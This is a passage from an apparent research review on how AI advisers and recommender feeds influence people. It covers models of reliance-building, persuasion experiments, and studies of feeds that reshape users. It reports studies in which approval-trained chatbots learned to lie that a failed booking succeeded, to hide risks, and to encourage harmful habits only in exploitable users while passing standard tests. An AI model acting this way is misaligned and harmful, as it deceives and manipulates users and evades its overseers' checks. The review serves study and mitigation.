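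He proves that a higher influence coefficient never raises the person's guarantee. The proof requires that the adviser can recommend anything the person might do anyway, which is realistic for a chatbot. An adviser with more influence can then imitate one with less by using the extra influence to tell people to do what they would have done anyway. Without this condition, more influence can hurt the adviser. For example, an app that could only say "copy" but earned more approval when students worked would do better if they ignored it.

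The guarantee falls by at most ε/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor, the weight of each round relative to the one before. If people follow the adviser one time in twenty (ε = 0.05) and γ = 0.9, the limit is 0.05/0.01 = 5, half of the possible total value of 10. The limit is this high because one piece of bad advice can spoil every later round, as when somebody gives up a job they can't get back. Bad advice on one homework assignment doesn't spoil the later ones, so the student would lose only 5%.

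### When building reliance pays

Whether an adviser has a reason to build reliance depends on its reward. Oberman assumes that the adviser maximises the approval it receives over time, and that people who already rely on it approve of the same answer more. In each round the adviser either gives the most helpful answer or sends a message that is slightly less useful but builds reliance. His example uses these numbers:

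- Approval gain α = 1: each extra percentage point of influence adds 0.01 to the approval in every later round.
- Cost c = 0.1: a message that builds reliance earns 0.1 less approval in the current round.
- Growth η = 0.01: such a message raises influence by 1% of the remaining independence. Reliance doesn't fade within a session.
- Discount factor γ = 0.95: approval in the next round counts for 95% as much as approval now.

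Suppose the student's app starts with no influence and sends one flattering message. It loses 0.1 at once and gains 0.01 in every later round. If the relationship never ends, those gains are worth

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + …) = 0.01 × 0.95/0.05 = 0.19.

The message is worth sending because the later gains total 0.19, which is more than the loss of 0.1. A less patient adviser would value those gains less. The gains equal the loss when 0.01 × γ/(1 − γ) = 0.1, which gives γ = 10/11, or about 0.909. At or below this patience threshold, the best policy is to give helpful answers in every round.

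Above the threshold, the adviser builds reliance early and then stops, because each further message adds less influence. At influence ε, another reliance-building message is worth 0.19 × (1 − ε), which equals the penalty of 0.1 when ε = 0.474. Starting from zero influence, the app would send 64 of these messages in a row, until the student follows about 47% of its messages, and give helpful answers from then on. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would keep building reliance until the student follows about 90%.

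Now suppose the session ends after τ rounds and her reliance returns to zero. A message in the first round can pay off only in the τ − 1 rounds that remain, so its later gains are worth 0.19 × (1 − 0.95^(τ−1)). This exceeds 0.1 only if 0.95^(τ−1) is below 0.474, which gives

τ > 1 + ln 0.474 / ln 0.95 ≈ 1 + 14.6 = 15.6.

The optimal adviser builds reliance in a 16-round session but never in a 15-round one. This threshold is the payback horizon. Sending the first message loses the adviser 0.1, and the message would gain it 0.102 over 16 rounds but only 0.097 over 15.

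The switch is abrupt, but its immediate effect is tiny. In the 16-round session, the best policy is to send only one such message, after which the student follows 1% of the advice for the remaining 15 rounds. The effect grows with session length. By the same calculation, the best policy over 50 rounds is to build reliance for the first 27, which raises influence to about 24%.

The result depends on the assumption that reliant users give higher ratings. If they didn't, the adviser would have no reason to encourage reliance. A predictor trained under Bengio and colleagues' consequence-invariant rule wouldn't either, because its training ignores approval. The discount factor describes what the adviser maximises, which can differ from how long people use it. A company could sell an assistant that remembers its customers for years but train it only to answer the current question well. Oberman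 treats memory, the length of the relationship and the discount factor as roughly the same thing, which makes long relationships look more dangerous than they need be.

### What a launch check, a cap and a reset limit

Oberman measures a person's loss against what they could have achieved at launch without the adviser, and divides it into two parts. Displacement is the harm from past steering. For example, if a financial assistant has persuaded a farmer to sell her land, she has lost the land even if she never listens to the assistant again. The channel loss is the reduction in the outcome she can guarantee herself that comes from still following some of the advice. Oberman then subtracts a credit if the adviser's actual messages are better for her than the worst possible ones.

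A launch check that ignores how long an adviser will operate can't provide a useful guarantee against large losses. In Oberman's version of the check, a developer certifies that people barely rely on the system at release, and that no single message can shift behaviour by more than the current influence coefficient, which is how often people follow the system's messages. The system always passes the second test, even as the coefficient rises, because a message that people follow 10% of the time can't shift their behaviour by more than 10%. Oberman proves that, for any level of influence certified at launch and any loss short of total, a patient enough adviser can pass the check at every step and still cause a greater loss. The proof doesn't show that every adviser will cause large losses.

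Some of this result follows from how he defines the check. A developer who kept comparing people's reliance with its level at launch would notice the rise, and stopping it there would mean enforcing a cap. But inspecting messages one at a time wouldn't be enough, because an app can build reliance without changing what the student does that evening. It can tell her to do exactly what she was already going to do and add that she works best when she works with it.

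A cap keeps the influence coefficient from exceeding a fixed level, whatever happens in the conversation. For example, a hospital could cap the software's influence on diagnoses at 60% by requiring doctors to make 40% of them without seeing its opinion. A cap limits the channel loss for any adviser, even a malicious one, but it doesn't limit displacement. Suppose a cap holds the assistant's influence at 5%, and the assistant tells the farmer every month to sell her land, which she would never do on her own. The chance that she still owns the land after five years is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%.

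Oberman also proves that the loss stays within the same limit, ε/(1 − γ)², if one counts it from launch and discounts later months, because a sale in the fifth year then matters little. With a monthly discount factor of 0.95, the limit is 0.05/0.0025 = 20, which is also the total value of keeping the land if each month is worth 1. A 5% cap therefore doesn't guarantee that the farmer keeps any of that value, although her actual loss in this example is about 9.7. For decisions that people can't reverse, a cap would have to be very low to offer much protection, and it would block good advice as well as bad.

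A periodic reset returns the influence coefficient to a starting value after a fixed number of rounds. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* had already listed resetting an oracle after each question as a way to prevent long-term manipulation of its users. Oberman adds a calculation of how often the reset must happen. If reliance returns to zero and sessions are no longer than the payback horizon, an approval-maximising adviser gains nothing by building reliance. But the reset doesn't limit the adviser's influence within a session. Somebody who starts every session following 60% of the advice can still lose a great deal, and the reset doesn't reverse past losses such as the farmer's land.

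Caps and resets can't replace each other. A cap leaves the adviser with the same reason to build reliance until it reaches the limit. A reset removes that reason but doesn't protect against an adviser that builds reliance for another reason, such as a habit learned from flattering text.

A real reset probably would not do what the model requires either. Oberman describes it as a memory wipe, but a developer can wipe only the assistant's memory, and the student will bring her habit of copying to the next session. If her reliance carries over, a flattering message in one session can still raise approval in the next, and the calculation with 15 rounds no longer applies. The developer could instead train the assistant so that only approval within the current session counts, as Armstrong and O'Rorke require of their low-bandwidth oracle. That would remove the incentive to raise approval in later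 sessions, even if the student remembered everything.

### What the model leaves out

The model represents all of a person's compliance with a single number. Most people would follow a chatbot's advice about a recipe more readily than its advice about a divorce, and an average wouldn't accurately describe either case. The number also depends only on the kind of messages the adviser sends, not on whether its advice was good. A driver whose navigation app sends her into a lake will probably trust it less afterward, but the model doesn't lower her reliance for that reason. Oberman leaves this out on purpose because he wants guarantees that hold however bad the advice is.

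The person in the model can't learn from advice. A real driver who hears "take the ring road" may infer that the motorway is blocked and choose a third road that the app never mentioned. Oberman shows that somebody who can use messages this way can guarantee at least as much as the person in the model, so his figures may overstate that driver's loss. He hasn't established whether the amount such a driver can guarantee falls steadily as the adviser's influence grows.

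The model assumes that what the person wants stays fixed. If the app gradually persuaded the student that solving problems herself was pointless, the model could not represent that change, which Oberman leaves for later work. The model also assumes that her ability stays fixed. But after a year of copying, she might be unable to solve the problems alone, and neither a cap nor a reset would restore the skill.

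None of the numbers in the example comes from observing people, and the conclusions are sensitive to them. If each message built reliance at 10% instead of 1%, the payback horizon would fall from 15.6 rounds to about two. Researchers do measure something close to the influence coefficient. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) describes the "switch fraction", the share of initially disagreeing decisions that users change to match the AI, though this also counts people who weighed the AI's reasons and found them convincing. Measurements of the growth rate are harder to find. According to *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, most studies cover single interactions and few track how reliance develops. Until somebody measures that growth, the model can show that session length matters, but a company can't use it to decide how long its sessions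 should be.

### Empowerment

Empowerment is an older measure, from information theory. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv, in *Empowerment* (2005), define it as the most information that an agent's actions could send to its own sensors some steps later, whether or not the agent ever takes those actions. They compare it to the number of moves open to a player in the board game Othello, where having more moves is usually better. An agent has three bits of empowerment if it can reliably bring about any of eight results it can tell apart. It has none if its actions change nothing it perceives.

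For a simple adviser, empowerment and Oberman's deviation agree at the extremes but differ in between. Suppose the student's app can say "solve it" or "copy it" and later sees which she did. The app has one bit of empowerment if she always obeys and none if she always ignores it. If she obeys half the time and otherwise solves the problem, the deviation is 0.5, but the empowerment is only 0.32 bits, because she might solve a problem after either instruction.

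The two measures differ more if the adviser never learns what happened. Klyubin and colleagues count only effects that the agent can perceive. If a chatbot persuades a man to emigrate and never hears from him again, it has no empowerment over his move by their measure. Oberman's measure compares the man's life with and without the advice, so it includes the move. Oberman's is clearly the better measure for judging how much an adviser can affect people.

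Empowerment also doesn't measure whether the available results matter to anyone. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows this with a person who has four possible goals and three steps in which to act. One assistant gives the person a board of seven switches unrelated to the goals. The person can flip one switch or none at each step, which makes 8³ = 512 different histories, or nine bits. Another assistant freezes the switches and lets the person reach any one of the goals at any step. This allows only 13 histories, or 3.7 bits, including the one in which the person does nothing. An assistant built to maximise the person's empowerment would choose the switchboard, which leaves the person unable to achieve any of their goals.

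Oberman rejects empowerment as a measure of loss for this reason. He acknowledges that his deviation measure has a similar weakness: total variation treats a small change and a catastrophic one as equal if they are equally probable. An early-warning system that officers obey half the time and a stationery adviser that clerks obey half the time both have a one-round deviation of 0.5, although the first can affect whether a war starts and the second only which paper clips are bought. Only the measure of what people can still guarantee by their own standards captures this difference.

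## Experiments on how far AI advice changes beliefs and conduct

An experiment can measure the baseline that Oberman's model takes as given. If researchers randomly choose which participants talk to a chatbot, the others show what people think or do without it. Researchers have run several such experiments, the largest with almost 77,000 participants. Most measured opinions, but a few measured conduct, such as signing a petition or giving money away. The methods that change opinions most are not always the ones that change conduct most.

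### Changed opinions

In 2024 Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with a chatbot had weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories, and they followed up after two months. Costello and other colleagues have since used chatbots to talk people into conspiracy beliefs as well, according to *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026).

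*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments. In these, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a language model. The experimenters had told the model which position to argue for. A control group had no persuasive conversation. The effect, measured as the difference between the groups' final ratings, was 9.4 points in the average condition. The same average could result from everyone moving about nine points or from one person in ten moving 94 points and the rest not moving.

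Participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges, or nine minutes. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 41% further than a 200-word message the model had written. Instructing the model to supply facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when it was told simply to be as persuasive as possible. Giving the model personal details about the participant added less than half a point.

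The models' factual claims were often wrong. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one version of GPT-4o to argue with information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and instructions, the persuasive effect reached 15.9 points and about 30% of claims were inaccurate. But the false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion. When they told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A model may get more claims wrong because it makes so many of them.

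The researchers also tried selecting replies for their effect on the reader, a practice Bengio and colleagues want to keep out of AI systems. A second model learned to predict how much a reply would change a participant's opinion. At every turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, and the participant saw the one with the highest prediction. For two freely available Llama models, this added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. For leading commercial models, it added only about 0.6 points to the effect. All these chatbots had instructions to persuade, with or without the selection, so the gain doesn't measure the difference between a persuader and a disinterested adviser.

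Experiments on elections give similar results. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, randomly assigned people to talk to a model that favoured one of the two leading candidates in an American, a Canadian or a Polish election. The conversations changed candidate preferences more than video adverts typically do. According to a published summary of the paper, about a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effect may not carry over to real politics. The results also concern preferences stated in a survey rather than votes.

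### Chatbots against professional persuaders

An effect of ten points is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could do in the same conversation, so Hackenburg and colleagues compared chatbots with several groups of people in 2025 and 2026. Participants weren't told which kind of partner they had. One group was 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinions 8.3 points further than a chat about a neutral topic did, and the chatbots moved them 4.6 points further than the debaters. Professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm did slightly worse than the debaters. Among participants who had opposed the position their partner argued for, 48% ended up supporting it after talking to a chatbot, compared with 24% to 34% for the groups of human persuaders.

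The chatbots' advantage seems to come from how much text they produce. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while a debater took a minute and a half to write 54. When the experimenters limited a chatbot to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against the AI. This is some evidence for limiting how much an oracle may say, as Armstrong and O'Rorke proposed, although their limits were far stricter. The restricted chatbot still moved opinions by almost ten points.

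Participants were poor at noticing errors. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost uncorrelated with participants' feeling that their partner had lied or made things up (r = 0.05). People may be better at judging reasons. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with a bad justification.

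Most of the change in opinion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants from their contests between chatbots and human persuaders to rate the same issues again, five to ten months after the conversations. Among the 2,782 who did, the chatbots' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. A change of 1.9 points could still matter in a close election if a campaign reached everybody. But these figures come from a few conversations with an unfamiliar persuader, and the experiments can't show whether an assistant that somebody consults every day would keep renewing the effect.

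### Changed conduct

In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots could get people to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and child poverty. Participants counted as having signed only if they went to a separate website, entered a name and email address and agreed to receive updates. The two experiments drew 17,950 responses from 14,779 people in the UK. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second. In the first experiment, it also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by about 8p.

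The conversations that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Arguing with facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for signatures, which it raised by 16.2 points. A mixture of all the strategies, including asking for small commitments and helping people plan how they would act, raised signatures by 23.7 points. Hackenburg and colleagues found no correlation between effects on opinions and effects on signatures, but they compared only 15 conditions in one experiment and eight in the other, so they could easily have missed a modest correlation.

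In the same study, opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signatures came mainly from people who already did. If a chatbot gets a longtime opponent of nuclear weapons to sign her first petition against them, it has changed what she does without changing what she thinks, so a study that measured only her opinion would record no effect.

The contest with the canvassers also measured donations. After talking to a chatbot or to one of 18 canvassers, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity for which the canvassers' firm had raised more than £800,000. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6p and the chatbot raised it by 21.3p. When the experimenters gave participants another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

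A signature takes a minute and the donation was at most a pound, so these results are weak evidence about whether a chatbot could persuade somebody to sell a house. The experimenters also paid people to take part, whereas a campaign's chatbot, like a canvasser at the door, would have to win people's attention before it could start persuading them.

### Chatbots that only advise

The experimenters told all these chatbots to persuade. Most people who ask a chatbot about a sore knee or a difficult manager want advice, and the chatbot's operator usually hasn't told it to argue for a particular conclusion.

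The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tested this more ordinary use by having 2,302 people in the UK talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025, *People readily follow personal advice from AI*). Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice. The rate was 77.7% when the model had personal information about the participant and 73.6% when it didn't. It stayed above 60% for advice on high-stakes decisions.

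The three-quarters rate doesn't show how often the advice changed what people did. A man who already plans to see a doctor about his knee can truthfully report that he followed the chatbot's advice to see one. The control group doesn't correct for this, because its members also received advice, about their hobbies, and 59.5% reported following it. To show how many people would have gone to the doctor anyway, the trial would have needed another group with similar problems and no chatbot.

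The influence coefficient depends heavily on the missing number, the share of participants who would have done what the chatbot advised even without the advice. A 75.6% rate of following the advice implies a coefficient of about 51% if that share is 50%, but only about 19% if it is 70%. Both estimates also assume that participants reported their conduct accurately, and some may have said what they thought the researchers hoped to hear.

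Following the advice had no measurable benefit over chatting about hobbies. People who discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse immediately afterwards, but by the follow-up the groups' well-being was the same. The trial can't show what effect bad advice would have had, because a filter replaced potentially harmful replies before participants saw them.

Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, did include a group that received no advice. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided in advance how much of the prize they would give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with another participant, and others with a chatbot that was given instructions explaining the lottery but wasn't told to argue for any amount. The average pledge was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person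 and £30.40 with no advice. None of these differences was statistically significant, but with only about 140 decision-makers in each group, the results are compatible with the chatbot's advice having anything from lowered the average pledge by about £10 to raised it by about £1.

Participants rated the chatbot as more trustworthy and more convincing than the human advisers, but high ratings don't prove influence. Much of the influence may have run from the participant to the chatbot. When Maier and colleagues asked the model directly how to split the money, it gave the whole £97 to charity all 20 times. In conversation with participants, it suggested giving £36.70 on average, almost the same as the human advisers. The chatbots endorsed the participant's plan in 87% of cases, compared with 47% for the human advisers.

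In the two donation experiments, a chatbot told to persuade affected donations and one told to advise did not. The instructions may not explain the difference, because the experiments also used different models, charities and sums. One involved a pound that participants already had, and the other a small chance of £97. The experiment with the canvassers also had about seven times as many decision-makers.

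A healthcare experiment shows that a chatbot can change conduct without anyone instructing it to persuade. According to *Directional AI Advice* (2026), giving patients access to a chatbot increased diagnostic testing and reduced prescribing in categories where doctors are known to prescribe too much. The chatbot influenced doctors through their patients, by changing what the patients knew and asked for. The paper attributes the direction of the change to the caution that developers train into their models. A developer who wants to avoid blame for a missed illness may make a chatbot quick to suggest tests, which a health service then has to pay for.

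### Signs of harm in ordinary conversations

In experiments, researchers choose the topic and length of the conversation. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, instead examined 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude during one week of December 2025. They call people situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements don't reflect their own values, or their actions conflict with those values. In their example, someone who cares about a local forest asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment misstates the person's view, the action conflicts with their values, even though they understand the facts.

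Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, because a transcript rarely shows what somebody values. They had Claude models rate this potential in each conversation from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs, as when the chatbot confirms a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. Severe potential of the other two kinds was rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

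They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and often to have acted on it, for example by confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, users had done something they apparently came to see as contrary to their values. Typically they had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then regretted it and made remarks such as "it wasn't me".

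Sharma and colleagues consider these rates a lower bound, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. That is plausible, but false positives could also inflate a rate this low. One in every 5,500 conversations would be enough to produce the entire 0.018%. In a check against human ratings, over 95% of the model's ratings fell within one level of the human's on the four-level scale, but this test is too coarse to rule out that error rate. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which gave them access to data that outsiders can't easily check.

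The transcripts also lack a comparison group, so we can't tell from them what users would have done without the chatbot. A man who sends his wife a cruel message that a chatbot drafted might otherwise have written a worse one himself, or he might have sent nothing.

Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a thumbs-up more often than average. This finding is relevant to Oberman's assumption that people who rely on an adviser approve of its answers more, although it doesn't show that reliance raised the ratings. It suggests that a developer who trains a model on approval could unintentionally reward answers of this kind.

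### What each position can claim

Karnofsky's side can point out that a person made the final choice in every experiment. Participants typed their names on the petition and decided what to do with the pound, and many declined. The effects on opinion had mostly faded within a year, and the effect on donations was undetectable within five months. But the text can matter even when a person makes the final decision. In the second petition experiment, people with the same freedom to refuse signed 19.7 percentage points more often because of the conversation they had just had.

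That result supports Yudkowsky's premise that different outputs lead people to do different things, because people were randomly assigned to conversations. It doesn't show that producing the text is an action. The 200-word messages in the 2025 experiments also changed opinions, and a leaflet with the same words would presumably have changed them too, though a leaflet isn't an agent.

Bengio and colleagues would count a chatbot as an agent if it was instructed to persuade, because it chooses its outputs for their effects when it adapts its arguments to win a signature. The largest effects therefore come from systems they would call agents. But this doesn't show that a disinterested adviser would have little influence. Such an adviser would supply facts, which were the most effective means of changing opinions. The healthcare experiment also found a consistent shift in conduct, although nobody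 had told the chatbot to cause one.

A direct test of their distinction would give the same questions to two versions of one model, one told to persuade and the other to inform, and compare the size and direction of the changes in people's beliefs and conduct. The informing version might change them just as much, but if it is disinterested, the direction won't depend on which outcome benefits its developer.

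## Recommender systems that change their users

Unlike a chatbot that writes its own arguments to persuade people, a ranked feed can influence them without writing anything. It orders posts, videos or articles that other people made. Most large social networks run one, so it is probably the most widely used kind of information-only system. Users can ignore any post they see or close the app, but they can't consider a post ranked so low that they never reach it.

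### How clicks become rankings

A typical feed works in a loop:

1. A model predicts how likely the user is to click on each available post.
2. The software sorts the posts by that prediction.
3. The user looks at the first few posts and clicks on some of them.
4. The company adds those clicks to the data on which it trains the next version of the model.

Suppose a woman would click on 11% of the gossip posts she notices and 10% of the cookery posts. The feed puts gossip first. If she notices every post at the top but only half of the posts below, the company will record clicks on 11% of the gossip and 5% of the cookery. Unless the engineers correct for position, the next model will rate her as more than twice as interested in gossip as in cookery, and the feed will show her even less cookery.

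So far, only the company's predictions about her have changed. But after a year of reading gossip, she may know who all the celebrities are and care what happens to them, which would make the prediction true. This can happen without anyone at the company wanting it, because the engineers only asked for accurate predictions and sorted the posts by them.

### Two ways to score better

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. It can score better by learning more about its users, or by changing its users until they are easier to predict. Suppose an app has 600 football fans, whose clicks it predicts correctly 90% of the time, and 400 people with mixed tastes, whose clicks it predicts correctly 60% of the time. If it shows so much football that 300 of the people with mixed tastes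 leave, its overall accuracy rises from 78% to about 86%, although it has not become better at predicting anyone.

The score doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of improvement, so the training method determines whether a system learns to change its users. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" when it exists but the learner behaves as if it didn't. They built small tests to find what makes a learner start acting on a hidden incentive.

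In one test, a learner repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect, and its reward also depends on its previous choice. Cooperating lowers its reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round. A learner that always cooperates gets 0 per round, and one that always defects gets −½. Training counts only the current round's reward, so the learner should defect. Cooperating corresponds to giving up a click today to make a user more predictable tomorrow.

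The simplest learners almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, a common technique in which many copies learn side by side and copies of the best fifth regularly replace the worst fifth. The learners now often cooperated, although the reward was the same. When the technique compares two copies, the habitual cooperator has 0 and the habitual defector has −½, so the technique keeps the cooperator, even though it would have earned more in that round by defecting. A company that runs several versions of its feed for a month and keeps the one with the most clicks makes a similar selection.

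Q-learning, a standard method, sometimes failed without any such selection. In three of five runs, a learner that was supposed to ignore the future still cooperated 80% to 90% of the time. It mostly repeated its last choice, so its records contained many rounds of cooperation after cooperation, which scored 0, and many of defection after defection, which scored −½. Cooperation therefore looked about as good as defection, although it always scored half a point less than defection would have in the same round.

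The paper also simulates a news site. In it, showing readers a topic always makes them more interested in that topic, and readers who dislike the top story visit less often. Over 20 trials, population-based training made the recommenders accurate sooner, but it also changed readers' interests more and changed the mix of readers faster. The extra change appeared only with recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, which suggests that a weak recommender may pass a test that a better one would fail. The simulation can't show how much real readers change, because the simulated readers are programmed to change.

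Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners through separate copies of the environment, so that the later benefit of each learner's actions went to whichever learner came next. This worked well in the small tests but not on the simulated news site.

### Training setups that reward changing the user

Whether a feed gains by changing people depends on what its developers score and when they score it.

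| How developers train or choose the system | Whether changing users improves its score |
|---|---|
| On a fixed record of past clicks | No, because the new system can't alter the record |
| On each new click, with no credit for later clicks | Not on the current click, though later clicks may become easier to predict |
| By running several versions and keeping the best | Yes, if the versions run long enough to change the users who supply the scores |
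| On total clicks over weeks or months | Yes, directly |
| On users' approval of each answer | Yes, even within a single exchange |

Consequence-invariant training rules out the last three. A feed that passes even the strictest version of this test can still change people by accident, as the gossip example shows, but it has no incentive to cause one change rather than another. Krueger and colleagues point out that this is often better than rewarding a system for keeping people as they are, because people also change their interests after hearing a good argument.

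In Oberman's model, building users' reliance was rewarded only in long sessions. But when the reward is user approval, influence can be rewarded much sooner if a message changes how the user feels about that message.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with chatbots. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated the chatbot's replies, and the researchers repeatedly trained it to produce more replies like those that got a thumbs-up. Conversations lasted only one or two exchanges.

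In one setting, a user asked the chatbot to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error. The user couldn't see the error and tended to give a bad rating when told about it, so the chatbot learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and the chatbot learned to leave out the risks when users who went ahead would rate it more highly.

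The most worrying result came from conversations that resembled therapy. Only 2% of the simulated users would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. Encouraging everyone would annoy the rest, but the chatbot could please everyone by telling the two groups apart. It learned to do this from the users' descriptions of themselves, and it continued to give the other 98% appropriate advice. On standard tests for flattery and toxic language, it scored no differently from the original chatbot.

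Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the manipulation. Adding safety examples to the training data did little, even when they made up three-quarters of it. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the data helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the ticket, but the chatbot then learned to talk users out of the trip, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

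The experiment shows that a developer who rewards approval can produce a manipulative chatbot without asking for one, even if only a small minority of users are easy to exploit. It doesn't show how common such users are, because no real people took part and the researchers wrote the instructions that made some users exploitable.

### Estimating the change before launch

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to estimate how a new ranking would change users before any of them see it. The method trains a model on past records of the lists users saw and the items they chose, so that it learns how tastes develop after different lists. For a new ranking, the model predicts what a user would choose from the first list, adds that choice to the user's history, predicts the next choice, and so on.

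It is harder to decide which changes are bad. Carroll and colleagues use two reference points rather than trying to define good changes. These are the tastes users started with and the tastes they would have developed if the lists had been random. The researchers compare users' tastes under the new ranking with both, asking how much users would have valued the chosen items with those other tastes. If a feed turns a jazz lover into a fan of car videos, she may enjoy the videos very much, but they are worth little by her original tastes.

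They tested the idea on simulated users, who choose more predictably when they have particular tastes. A ranking that maximised immediate engagement scored 5.71 on engagement, and one that maximised long-term engagement scored 7.49. But the short-term ranking's choices were worth 1.99 when judged by the users' original tastes, and the long-term ranking's were worth −0.08. The long-term ranking had pushed users strongly towards a narrow range of tastes, and the short-term ranking had pushed them less far in the same direction.

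Carroll and colleagues then trained a long-term ranking that was also rewarded for items users would have valued with their original tastes or with the tastes they would have developed from random lists. Engagement fell to 5.28, but the value of its choices, judged by users' original tastes, rose to 6.21. A similar ranking trained only on predicted users still did far better on these measures than one without the extra reward.

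Nobody can check the model's estimates against real users' true tastes. The method also needs an assumption about how tastes lead to choices, and the researchers deliberately designed the simulation to reward manipulation. Even the reference points are debatable. Someone who discovers a love of opera through a feed has moved away from her original tastes, and the method would penalise the feed for this unless random lists would have changed her tastes in the same way. Carroll and colleagues accept that their measures will penalise some harmless rankings.

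### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to replace the usual ranking in real users' Facebook and Instagram feeds with a chronological one, which puts the newest posts first. Iyer (2023) reports in *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* that the change lasted about three months and that users spent much less time on both platforms. On Facebook, the share of content from politically like-minded sources fell from 53.7% to 48.1%. Uncivil content fell by almost half, but content from untrustworthy sources rose by more than two-thirds.

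The experiment found no significant difference in polarisation, knowledge of the news or political participation. Two related experiments also found no significant effect on polarisation. One removed reshared posts, and the other reduced content from like-minded sources by about a third.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, made a narrower change and did find an effect. *Science* published the study in 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Participants installed a browser extension that rearranged their feeds on X, formerly Twitter, so the researchers didn't need the company's permission. A language model checked each political post for eight features, such as animosity towards the other party or opposition to cooperating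 with it. The extension treated a post as hostile if it had at least four of them.

The experiment ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, with three days of normal use followed by a week of altered feeds, and 1,256 people completed it. For some, the extension moved hostile posts far down the feed. For others, it added hostile posts that agreed with their politics. Each group had a control group with unaltered feeds. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm):

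- Seeing fewer hostile posts made them 2.11 degrees warmer (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06).
- Seeing more hostile posts made them 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79).

While they were using X, participants who saw more hostile posts also reported about 5 points more anger and 4 points more sadness on 100-point scales, and those who saw fewer reported similar decreases. A survey the day after the experiment ended did not detect these emotional effects. Piccardi and colleagues calculate that the changes in warmth equal about three years of the trend in American polarisation, but the survey was too early to show whether those changes lasted.

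Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested the ranking that X used in 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could measure the effect of turning the ranking on as well as off.

Turning on the ranked feed moved opinions in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Turning the ranking off had no significant effect on any of these opinions,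 although that part of the experiment had about three times as many participants. Neither change affected party identity or hostility towards the other party.

### Why the results differ

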